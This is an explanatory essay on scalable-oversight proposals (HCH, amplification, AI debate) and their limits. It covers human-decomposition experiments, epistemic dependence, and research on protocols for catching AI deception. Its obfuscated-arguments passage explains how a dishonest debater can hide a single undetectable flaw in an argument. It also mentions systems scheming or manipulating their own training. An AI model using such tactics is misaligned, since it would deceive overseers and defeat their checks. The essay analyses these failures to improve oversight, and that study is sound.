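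The critics' evidence is mostly everyday experience. A business owner with legal training would usually write a better contract than an owner who knows only the business and a lawyer who knows only the law, even though lawyers and clients have had centuries to improve how they divide the work. On an engineering team, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to learn that the customer never needed such a precise laser. Someone who receives only the question about the laser will suggest neither. Ten engineers therefore explain things to one another constantly, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. On this view, replacing them with 100 people who each work a tenth as long would ruin the project. The critics also point to Ought's relay on programming puzzles, which went badly.

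Defenders reply that the copies in HCH all want the same thing, whereas employees compete for budgets and promotions. In economists' models of the firm, most waste comes from differences of interest and would disappear if everyone shared one goal. But people who share a goal still don't know one another's circumstances. Early in the Covid pandemic, the residents of one shared house trusted each other to be honest about risks but still spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. The negotiations mostly ended when they agreed on a price of $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price conveyed information they would otherwise have had to explain at length. Startups with 20 people who all want the company to succeed also have trouble coordinating. Shared goals would probably make HCH work better than a typical bureaucracy, but H would still not know what her question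 left out.

HCH also has free labour. A company that spent 99% of its wages on planning and checking would go bankrupt, but a tree of copies could have ten people look for what a question had omitted and a hundred more check their findings. And while a company has to teach its way of working to each new employee, developers who use the same model in every position only have to work out a protocol once. At least one prominent critic accepts this second advantage, but thinks that such protocols should then be central to the proposals and that researchers should test them on people now. The checkers, however, would also have little time and see only a piece of the problem. And if extra coordination kept improving results, one would expect successful companies to spend most of their money on it, but few of them do.

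The comparison leaves out advantages that employees have over H, such as remembering last month and being able to ask a colleague what a request is for, so it doesn't show whether HCH would do better or worse than a company. It is strong evidence against assuming that an arbitrary problem can be split, but much weaker evidence about a particular task for which someone has designed and tested a protocol.

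How well people split questions also depends on what they know beforehand. The definition of HCH allows H to be a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, who sees a question for the first time, answers it and leaves. It also allows H to be a lookup table, in which a team of safety researchers has written down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions each one calls for and some simple code to combine the answers. Or the team could write a manual on how to split questions safely, train H to use it and monitor her work. The manual would rely on H to handle questions that nobody had listed, just as a trained translator can translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations.

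A manual can supply context that the person who writes a question forgets. For instance, researchers could include a rule that H should ask about wheelchair users whenever a question concerns public transport. But they then have to foresee what will matter, and much of the original appeal of HCH was that ordinary human good sense would deal with unforeseen problems. A trained person keeps some of this good sense and will, for example, recognise a question with a typing error, which a lookup table would fail to match. But the more closely she follows the manual, the more the result depends on the people who wrote it.

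### Flaws that nobody can find

Even if a question splits into parts that people can judge, the resulting argument may not be trustworthy. In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument in which the honest one would not know which part was wrong. Both debaters can tell that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

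In a version with numbers, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. If the number weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the candidates into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain that factor and claims that neither does. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and there is no known way to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. After 20 rounds of halving, Alice has made about a million claims, and all but one of them are true.

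The trick also works outside number theory. To defend a false answer F, Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is false. If A is true, it cannot imply something false, so her second claim is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. She can defend both claims by the same method, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

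Obfuscation can occur even when no context is missing. Whether one given number divides another is a self-contained question that a judge could answer with a calculator, but it is hard to know which of the many such questions to ask.

An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to a judge. If Bob gives a long and correct proof, Alice can say it probably contains an error she can't locate. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and another who doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano thought debaters could deal with the example about factors, since Bob could explain why a search for factors proves so little. They found nothing similar to distinguish the dishonest arguments in the physics debates. Honest arguments there were also long, and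 two that were less than half finished already had about 30 steps each. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. The researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

Amplification has an equivalent problem when a person splits a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting tree may look good until someone unpacks all of it.

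Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. If at least a tenth of the steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, 44 random checks will find an error 99% of the time. If one wrong step in a million is enough, 44 checks will find it about once in 23,000 attempts. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power can solve only problems in the class MA, not all of those in PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of problems with proofs short enough to write out and for a computer to check, with a small chance of error.

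Many sound conclusions may fall outside this limit. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something, but they can rarely write an argument for it in a reasonable time that a layperson could check at every step.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters would want to split an argument instead of writing all of it down. A version of the argument that a person could judge may have far too many steps to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters then use the short version as a guide to the long one and expand only the disputed parts. This makes debate vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, because the flaw may be in a part that nobody expanded.

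*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by having Alice write out every step. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the existing studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Alice carries out the plan and records the reason for every decision. When she discards a study, she also estimates how likely a person is to agree that it has a clear flaw, say 75%. Bob reads the whole record and can challenge any one decision. Human raters then judge that decision alone, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her.

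The number of human judgements this takes does not grow with the length of the record, provided that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. But with the constants in the published protocol, even the most favourable cases would need millions of judgements about the disputed step. The more basic limitation is that somebody must be able to produce the entire record. For a complex piece of software, the record would have to explain in advance how and why every part works.

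### Probabilities in place of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to splitting claims but changed who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and splits it further. In each round, she gains points if Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other. At the last step, a person judges the remaining claim.

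Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, while also saying that they are not all true together. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

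Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. He only has to be as uncertain as the situation warrants.

The proof that Alice does best by being honest requires that she can correctly answer every question in her own argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-answers have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a low ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. Changing the answer would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, ρ is 100.

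For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, for nearly all questions that meet the conditions. For any strategy that Alice might adopt, there is also a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and holds her average reward to

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin of error. Alice therefore does best when her answers are right. The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even when her argument is unstable, so Bob can resist obfuscation whether or not the conditions are met.

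The guarantee about training is more demanding. It assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 25,600. Alice also has to keep the number of subclaims per round small, because each additional one multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because its procedure would need to know the right answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

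This safeguard also lets Bob defeat true arguments. If a proof needs every one of its steps, he can give each step a slightly low probability and so doubt the conclusion, and the protocol provides no way to check whether his doubt is justified. It therefore rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. Barnes and Christiano's question of how to recognise the honest ones remains open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical steps in the proof language Lean, while debate handles conclusions that rest on much uncertain evidence. They hope that most questions belong to one kind or the other, but don't know whether they do.

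In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) arrive at a similar condition with only one AI system. They doubt that developers can count on having two debaters of equal ability, one of whom tells the truth. In their main protocols, a single system shows that it has carried out a task correctly, and a checker repeats a few of the human judgements that the result depends on. This works if the result would stay the same when a small share ε of those judgements changed. The number of judgements that one of the protocols needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε, or on the order of a hundred if the result would stay the same despite errors in 1% of them. Other researchers had already proved that no protocol of this kind works for every task. If the result depends on every judgement, the checker may have to repeat them all.

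Chen and colleagues think it natural to expect a result to survive one human mistake, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn is not worth much. Where a result lacks this robustness, developers could put the same question to several people and take the majority answer. But Chen and colleagues' leading example is a long legal contract, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Asking five lawyers about each clause reduces the chance of misjudging it, but one disastrous clause among a thousand still ruins the contract, and a spot check would probably miss that clause.

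### Disputed judgements and shared mistakes

Conclusions that can survive a few errors usually rest on many pieces of evidence, which someone has to weigh and combine. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone must then turn this research into a single probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal.

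Many of the judgements along the way have no clear criteria for success, and people get them systematically wrong. Splitting a question does not remove errors that everyone shares. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance, the luminiferous aether. If someone had split a question about light among a hundred physicists, many of their answers would have assumed the aether existed. Experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity eventually corrected the mistake. AI developers may not get that chance, because the first clear evidence that a safety assessment was wrong could be harm done by the system they released.

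Combining the answers is a separate problem, even when each answer is correct. In the earlier example of ten papers that rest on one theory, suppose each paper, taken alone, would double the odds that the new system is safe. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 1,024, but because these ten share a theory, the right figure may be close to 2. AI agents make such overlaps more likely because they share training data and often weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The people who review their work also share biases.

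Someone who compares the papers two at a time can still miss how they are connected. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts, namely how each coin landed and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in this way. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do this fails at once.

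Most oversight schemes combine their parts by simple rules. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, which can't represent ten uncertain results that overlap in unknown ways. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can describe how the subclaims in one round depend on one another, but the work this takes limits him to a handful at a time. An agent could pick the few papers that matter most, but people would then have to trust its choice.

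Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people with fewer results to check and combine. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. But if the original papers shared a mistaken theory, new studies based on the same theory could score very well.

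## Memory, learning and expertise built up over years

However well someone splits a question, people still have to answer the parts, and good answers often depend on years of learning. A doctor may suspect a rare disease within a minute of meeting a patient, but only because she has seen thousands of others. The objection is that much of the knowledge and intuition behind good thinking cannot be conveyed to a stranger in 15 minutes, so a tree of strangers would lack it however large it grew.

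### Facts, skills and half-finished work

The objection is weakest for facts, because people can write them down. In an example from Christiano, an assistant cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, because it has not combined the facts it already has. A person with 20 seconds asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The answers are 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar, so sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

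Skills are harder to pass on. Most people see 8 × 5 and think of 40 without noticing any steps in between. We can think of each person as having a library of such operations, which the brain carries out unconsciously and which feel like single steps. Practice adds to the library, but it can take thousands of hours. Developers could choose an expert as H, who would start with a better library but could not add much to it during one episode.

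This also complicates the claim that ordinary thinking is already factored. Someone who works out 12 × 17 by adding 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 still gets each part from a process she can't observe. Splitting a problem has to stop at steps a person can simply do, and which steps those are depends on their experience.

Christiano has described an extreme case, in which a person's brain contains a random function f that turns any string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The only way to find f's value for a string is to read the string to the person, one digit a second, and ask. If every episode lasts N seconds, a tree can find the value for any string of up to N digits, but no number of episodes can find it for a string of N + 1 digits. With 15-minute episodes, the limit is 900 digits.

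If f is only noise, nothing useful is lost. But if f contains something useful, such as a way of making accurate predictions, an AI system that has learned f may outcompete one built from short episodes. The example shows that such a limit is possible, but it doesn't show that doctors or chess players have one, since real expertise isn't random and short cases usually reveal something about longer ones.

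Some skills take much less than years to learn. *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2021) starts from the observation that people can quickly learn to reason about unfamiliar problems, which was difficult for neural networks at the time. An H with a good tutorial might therefore learn a narrow method within her 15 minutes.

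Someone in the middle of a problem has a third thing that a stranger lacks, a temporary picture of what she has tried, what she has ruled out and what looks suspicious. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues studied the part of this picture held in working memory, the small store of information people can use at any one moment. They had 114 people play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares contain mines. The game picked one square at a time, and players said whether it held a mine before seeing the answer. Some players could see earlier answers on the board, while others had to remember them.

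Both groups started about equally well, but the players who had to remember became less accurate as the game went on. Players also began with higher accuracy when the order of the squares kept the demands on their memory low.

In a second experiment, 55 people chose their own order and could see only nine squares at a time. They marked 92% of squares correctly on average. Cheyette and colleagues best predicted participants' behaviour with a computer model that had a memory of 13.8 bits, about as much information as 14 yes-or-no answers. The model took its own memory limit into account, worked on a few squares at a time and started afresh when a subproblem became too complicated.

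These results partly support factored cognition. Even a person working alone solves such a puzzle in small pieces, and written results can replace memory. But everything that matters in Minesweeper is on one small board, and players in the second experiment finished one in about two and a half minutes. A programmer who has spent a month on a piece of software keeps most of what she has learned in long-term memory, which this experiment did not test.

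### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought's relay experiment tested whether one person could continue a half-finished problem from another person's notes. It ran from September to November 2018 and used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this, took over for ten minutes. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone, and expected the relay to be much slower.

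The person who first proposed the game imagined players keeping a list of tasks. One player would investigate approach A and summarise how promising it was, others would do the same for B and C, and a later player would read the summaries and choose. The proposer thought such work would be impossible with ten-second turns and quite a bit easier with two-week turns.

The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which is within the time one person would have needed. But a few players did much of the work, and they divided their time among many problems. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so they ended after 50 minutes at most, and some of them might have succeeded if more people had joined.

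The results varied a lot between problems. On Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by one in the eighth decimal place, so the problem still counted as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players, who each spent ten minutes on Pandigital Step Numbers, for a total of nearly seven hours. The problem is to count long numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits each number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was hardly enough to understand either.

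One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. On a few problems, reading took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a task they could do without knowing the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began to mark text with brackets and strikethroughs to show others what to skip, and on one problem they spent several turns just cleaning up the notes.

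Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. It had not run a careful comparison, and players might have improved with practice at splitting problems and coordinating. The project's leader later said the experiment had not been very informative about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures.

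Every player in the relay inherited the whole problem and all the notes, whereas a worker in a tree sees one subquestion. Ought ran experiments with software for trees in 2019, and it thought the relay would matter less if trees turned out to be the more important arrangement. A tree would have spared the players the ten-page document, but it would not obviously have helped with the bug, because someone would still have had to suspect that line and ask about it.

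### Ramanujan and the unread textbook

Some of the hardest cases for factored cognition are insights that the thinker can't explain. In a well-known story, a friend read the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle about a man who lives on a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers below his own add up to the same total as those above it. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer must be a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, the answer came to him.

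A tree could solve the original puzzle. By algebra, the man's house number must be the square root of the sum of all the house numbers on the street, so that sum must be a perfect square. About 450 people could each check one possible street length with a calculator. One of them would find that 288 houses give a total of 41,616, which is 204², so the man lives at number 204. But this would not give them Ramanujan's general rule, and neither of the two steps he described suggests a smaller question to ask.

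One response is that Ramanujan was less unusual than he seems. People tend to call a thought intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. If someone feels that a conjecture is true and then finds a short proof, they cite the proof and stop mentioning intuition, although the proof wasn't what convinced them. On this view, nearly all of everyone's thinking is unconscious, and Ramanujan's unconscious reasoning was just longer than most people's. This doesn't help H, who can't reproduce in 15 minutes the reasoning that Ramanujan did without knowing how.

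Christiano answers that a tree can replace a flash of insight with a search, in which many people propose ideas or try possibilities at random and others judge the results. He recognises that a search through enough candidates may find one that fools the judges instead of one that solves the problem. The method therefore depends on whether people can judge a proposal securely in small steps, even if nobody can say where it came from.

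A critic objected that brute-force search is far too slow to compete with other AI systems. Christiano replied that the tree doesn't have to be fast, since developers use it only to train a fast model. The reply works best for results like Ramanujan's, which other mathematicians could test. A judge has much less to check when an experienced scientist senses that one line of research deserves three years and another doesn't.

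A more ordinary test is to give people the hardest exercise in a textbook they have not read. At 250 words a minute, reading a 200,000-word book once would take 54 people 15 minutes each, and no one would read more than 2% of it. They could summarise chapters and look up definitions for one another. But textbooks usually put easier exercises before the hard ones because readers need the practice, which they can't get from a summary.

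In 2016 Christiano described an even harder version, in which people who have never encountered calculus have a day each to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach needs at least one person who understands the theory, but a beginner may not be able to understand it in a day, whatever they are shown. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem and did not offer a solution.

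At least one researcher sympathetic to factored cognition does not expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and doubts that Ought expected it either. Ought chose these hard tasks because success would have supported an argument for safety, while failure would not have shown that factored cognition is impossible. A tree with millions of machine participants might still succeed where 50 people fail. This is a fair point, but it means that feasible experiments can do little to disprove the idea, so developers would need other evidence before relying on it.

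### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization for his question in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* because he wanted something that no everyday comparison could convey. A beginner can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without a real grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if such a comparison existed, he thought a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He admitted that the example was slightly obsolete because researchers had already stopped using the method.

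He also understood that the people in Christiano's scheme might be less capable than average, and was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Yudkowsky also argued that amplification works only if the people in the tree would become very capable given unlimited time, because they have only their own opinions to tell them whether they are improving. For example, a neural network that plays Go might choose somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for 200 more, and train again. If the original network would eventually stop improving, so would the whole procedure, because no outside score shows which moves are stronger. AlphaGo had such a score, since every game ends in a win or a loss.

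Christiano accepted this and said he thought they would. In his view, even people with only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization for the experiments he proposed, because developing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. He believed his approach could do things that seemed even harder to him, but he did not know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder. The exchange ended without the two agreeing on a test.

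In a later discussion, a critic argued that the picture a scientist builds up may be too large to pass on. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as planning a factory's output, keeps everything it needs in one table, so a new person could take over after every step. Creative research produces a much larger record of places searched, judgements made and related attempts. A scientist might need a week to absorb it all and run out of time before doing anything new, and the next scientist would need a week as well.

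Christiano replied that it was an open question whether a large group could share such a record among its members, and asked for an example of scientific understanding that it could not share. He did not accept calculus as an example, arguing that if people can write a subject down as formal rules, they can distribute it among many workers. Intuition then helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by following the rules, but a tree can work slowly. Someone can apply the rule that turns x³ into 3x² without knowing what a derivative is. This is a good account of how short-lived people could use calculus, but a less convincing one of how they could invent it, because the rules did not exist yet and somebody had to see which definitions were worth making.

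### Substitutes for years of practice

Thousands of people in the tree could study a subject in short episodes and improve the notes for those who follow, just as editors condense old research for students. In at least one relay document, players proposed giving some turns entirely to this work. Better notes shorten the time needed to catch up, but Ought conceded that they may not capture a skill that takes years to learn.

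Christiano separates knowledge about the world from the ability to learn. If a doctor has learned from thousands of scans which shadows are dangerous, a tree with no scans can't recover that knowledge. He doesn't count this as a failure, because he would give the tree the scans and ask whether it could learn to read them. More generally, he asks whether a group of people who had never trained for a task could eventually learn to do it from the evidence, and nobody in this debate has shown that they could.

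Storing results would also help. In a comment on Christiano's definition of HCH, Vaniver noted that a tree might prove the same mathematical result thousands of times in different branches, because no branch has access to the others' work. A shared store of answers would prevent this, and a store of successful ways to split questions would save people from having to reinvent them. Companies keep some of what their employees learn in this way, although reading a procedure for diagnosing engine faults does not give someone a mechanic's expertise.

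Another remedy is to give each person longer. If an episode lasts T minutes and catching up takes c minutes, the share left for new work is:

(T − c) / T

In the worst turns of the relay, catching up took the whole turn (c = T = 10), which left no time for further work, so adding players would not have helped. One critic who doubts that half-hour episodes can work thinks a week might be enough. If catching up took one or two days of that week, 71% to 86% of the time would remain.

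Longer episodes are expensive. In the puzzle experiments on iterated amplification, H was called up to 24,000 times. If each call took a week, that would add up to about 500 working years. A large company could pay for that, but realistic tasks would probably need far more calls. Longer episodes also lose some of the ease of supervision that made short ones attractive.

Finally, the expertise can stay in the model. A language model trained on thousands of mathematics books can already do calculus before it takes H's place, so nobody has to teach calculus to each new copy. Distillation is supposed to add to this expertise, much as AlphaGo's neural network learned from slow searches which moves were promising. But that network learned only between games, whereas a person's judgement of a problem can improve while she is working on it.

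This is probably the best explanation of how short episodes could produce expert work, but it helps less with supervision. If only the model has the expertise, the person supervising it has to trust its intuition or ask for reasons she can check. Like Ramanujan, the model may be poor at giving such reasons.

### A faster wheel that nobody understands

People have also produced good work without being able to explain it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their times to the next student in the chain. Part of each student's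 reward depended on how well the next one did.

Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the centre, and it gains more energy when the centre of mass starts higher. After the attempts, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would arrive first.

The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds, closing roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' wheels and the fastest possible wheel. Understanding did not improve, as the average score on the ten pairs was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

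So work can improve along a chain of people who each have little time and do not know why it is improving. This counts against the view that a group can achieve only what one of its members understands, although a wheel with four weights is much simpler than general relativity. But every student could time the wheel, and they used the times to decide which changes to keep. Yudkowsky said a tree of people lacks this kind of outside score. Workers who improve a plan for a safe AI system have no comparable test. They can only judge whether the plan looks safer, and repeatedly choosing changes that way may produce a plan that looks safe but isn't.

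Even with a reliable score, this sort of progress would be a poor basis for oversight. The fifth student had a fast wheel but could not reliably predict how a different arrangement would behave. A supervisor in the same position could confirm that an AI system had done well on past tests but would struggle to predict its behavior in a new situation.

Derex and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help. In another 14 chains, students could write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on with their results. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the weights' distance from the centre, 17 one about energy, and only six one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

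Students who inherited half of the explanation mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They ended up understanding that half better than students with no theory, and the other half worse, probably because they had seen fewer wheels that could have taught them about it. With only two factors, the gain and the loss cancelled out. Derex and colleagues think this would be unlikely in a problem with many factors, where a better grasp of one would have to make up for a worse grasp of all the others. H similarly depends on other people's notes, and a confidently stated but incomplete explanation could keep her from looking where the mistake is.

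## Reliance on other people for knowledge, criticism and values

The students with the wheel received a few numbers, and sometimes a short note, from one other person. People normally depend on one another far more than that, and critics of short, isolated episodes of thought often conflate three claims about this dependence: that people know most things through others, that they reason poorly alone and better when someone answers back, and that living among other people forms a person's values and keeps those values stable. The evidence for each claim is different, and copies of H, written sources and AI debaters can replace the missing people better in some cases than in others.

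### Knowing things through other people

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them.

Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe a claim p without any evidence for it if A has such evidence and B has good reason to think that A has looked into p properly. B's reasons are unusual because they are evidence about A, not about p. They don't strengthen the case for p, and a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. B may also be unable to follow that evidence. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never check the theory of relativity, however long he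 tried, but he still thinks that believing it is reasonable.

In a 2021 review described by SciTechDaily, Steven Sloman, Richard Patterson and Aron Barbey say that people "outsource" much of their understanding. For example, a patient follows a doctor's advice without learning what the doctor knows, and even the correct use of a word can depend on what other people know.

Scientists also rely on other people's knowledge. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the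 paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to the theory that the results might require.

Hardwig describes the general pattern like this:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in the group has all the evidence for p. Hardwig says we must accept either that D and E can know p without having the evidence, or that only the group knows p, in which case its members can say "we know" but not "I know".

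The pattern looks much like a tree of units of deliberation, and it is good evidence that a group can establish things that no member could establish alone. But the physicists had years of different training and reasons to trust one another's competence. In a tree of copies, H has an excellent reason to trust her helpers' honesty, but they have the same training as she does, so none of them is a cardiologist unless she is.

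Written sources fill much of this gap, since a textbook lets H rely on its author much as she would rely on a colleague. She still has to decide which authors to trust. Hardwig thinks a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and can rank experts only by asking other experts. A critic of HCH similarly argues that someone who can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery probably can't tell who could, and that passing the question down a tree of copies doesn't help. Hardwig is more optimistic about ordinary life, where people can usually find someone better informed who knows whom to ask. H could do something similar by following written references and reviews, where they exist.

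People may also learn things from talking with others that they can't learn from reading. *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (Collins, Clark and Shrager, 2008) debates how far a person's thinking depends on tools and other people. The sociologist Harry Collins had spent decades among gravitational wave physicists. He had never done an experiment in their field, but he spoke its technical language well enough to pass a test modelled on the Turing test. He believed that people can acquire this fluency only by taking part in a community's conversation, however much they read. If so, an H who reads about a field for 15 minutes will miss things that would sound wrong to any insider.

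Language models have since learned to write fluently about technical subjects mostly from text, so Collins's claim can't be true of every kind of learner, though it may still be true of people. If it is, a model that takes H's place could have a fluency that the real H lacks, and she would be poorly placed to judge how the model uses it.

AI debaters can supply expertise whenever the judge needs it, but she may not be able to tell which one is right. According to Hardwig, a layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is good. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some other basis. Debate produces this disagreement on purpose, so the judge faces the same problem unless the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a step she can check herself.

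Hardwig allows laypeople one other reason not to defer to an expert, which is evidence that the expert is biased or lying. He thinks such evidence matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. Developers reward both debaters for winning, so the judge has this reason to be wary of both, and she has to hope that each will expose the other's bias or lies.

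### Reasoning alone and reasoning with an opponent

Even someone who has all the relevant facts may use them badly. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), distinguish reasoning, in which people consider an argument for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, from the unconscious inferences that produce most of our beliefs. They propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. The usual view is that it evolved to improve each person's own beliefs and decisions. Arguments help protect listeners from being misled, because listeners who don't trust a speaker enough to take a claim on faith can check the argument for it.

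The theory predicts that people will be good at finding faults in other people's arguments but will look mainly for support when they produce their own. In one line of research, participants thought alone about a question, such as what causes failure at school, and then defended their answer. They generally failed to anticipate counterarguments. But when researchers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all could argue against the different verdict.

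Groups can do much better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, showing for example E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, while groups in one set of experiments reached a success rate of 80%.

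Mike Oaksford and colleagues suggested instead that the group may recognise its cleverest member and copy the answer, or that people may try harder in company. Mercier and Sperber reply that transcripts show most participants changing their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them. General intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on the task, so it would be a poor guide to whom to copy. As for effort, groups usually accomplish less than their members' abilities would suggest, and higher pay rarely improves people's reasoning.

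A simple calculation supports them. If each of five people has an independent 10% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

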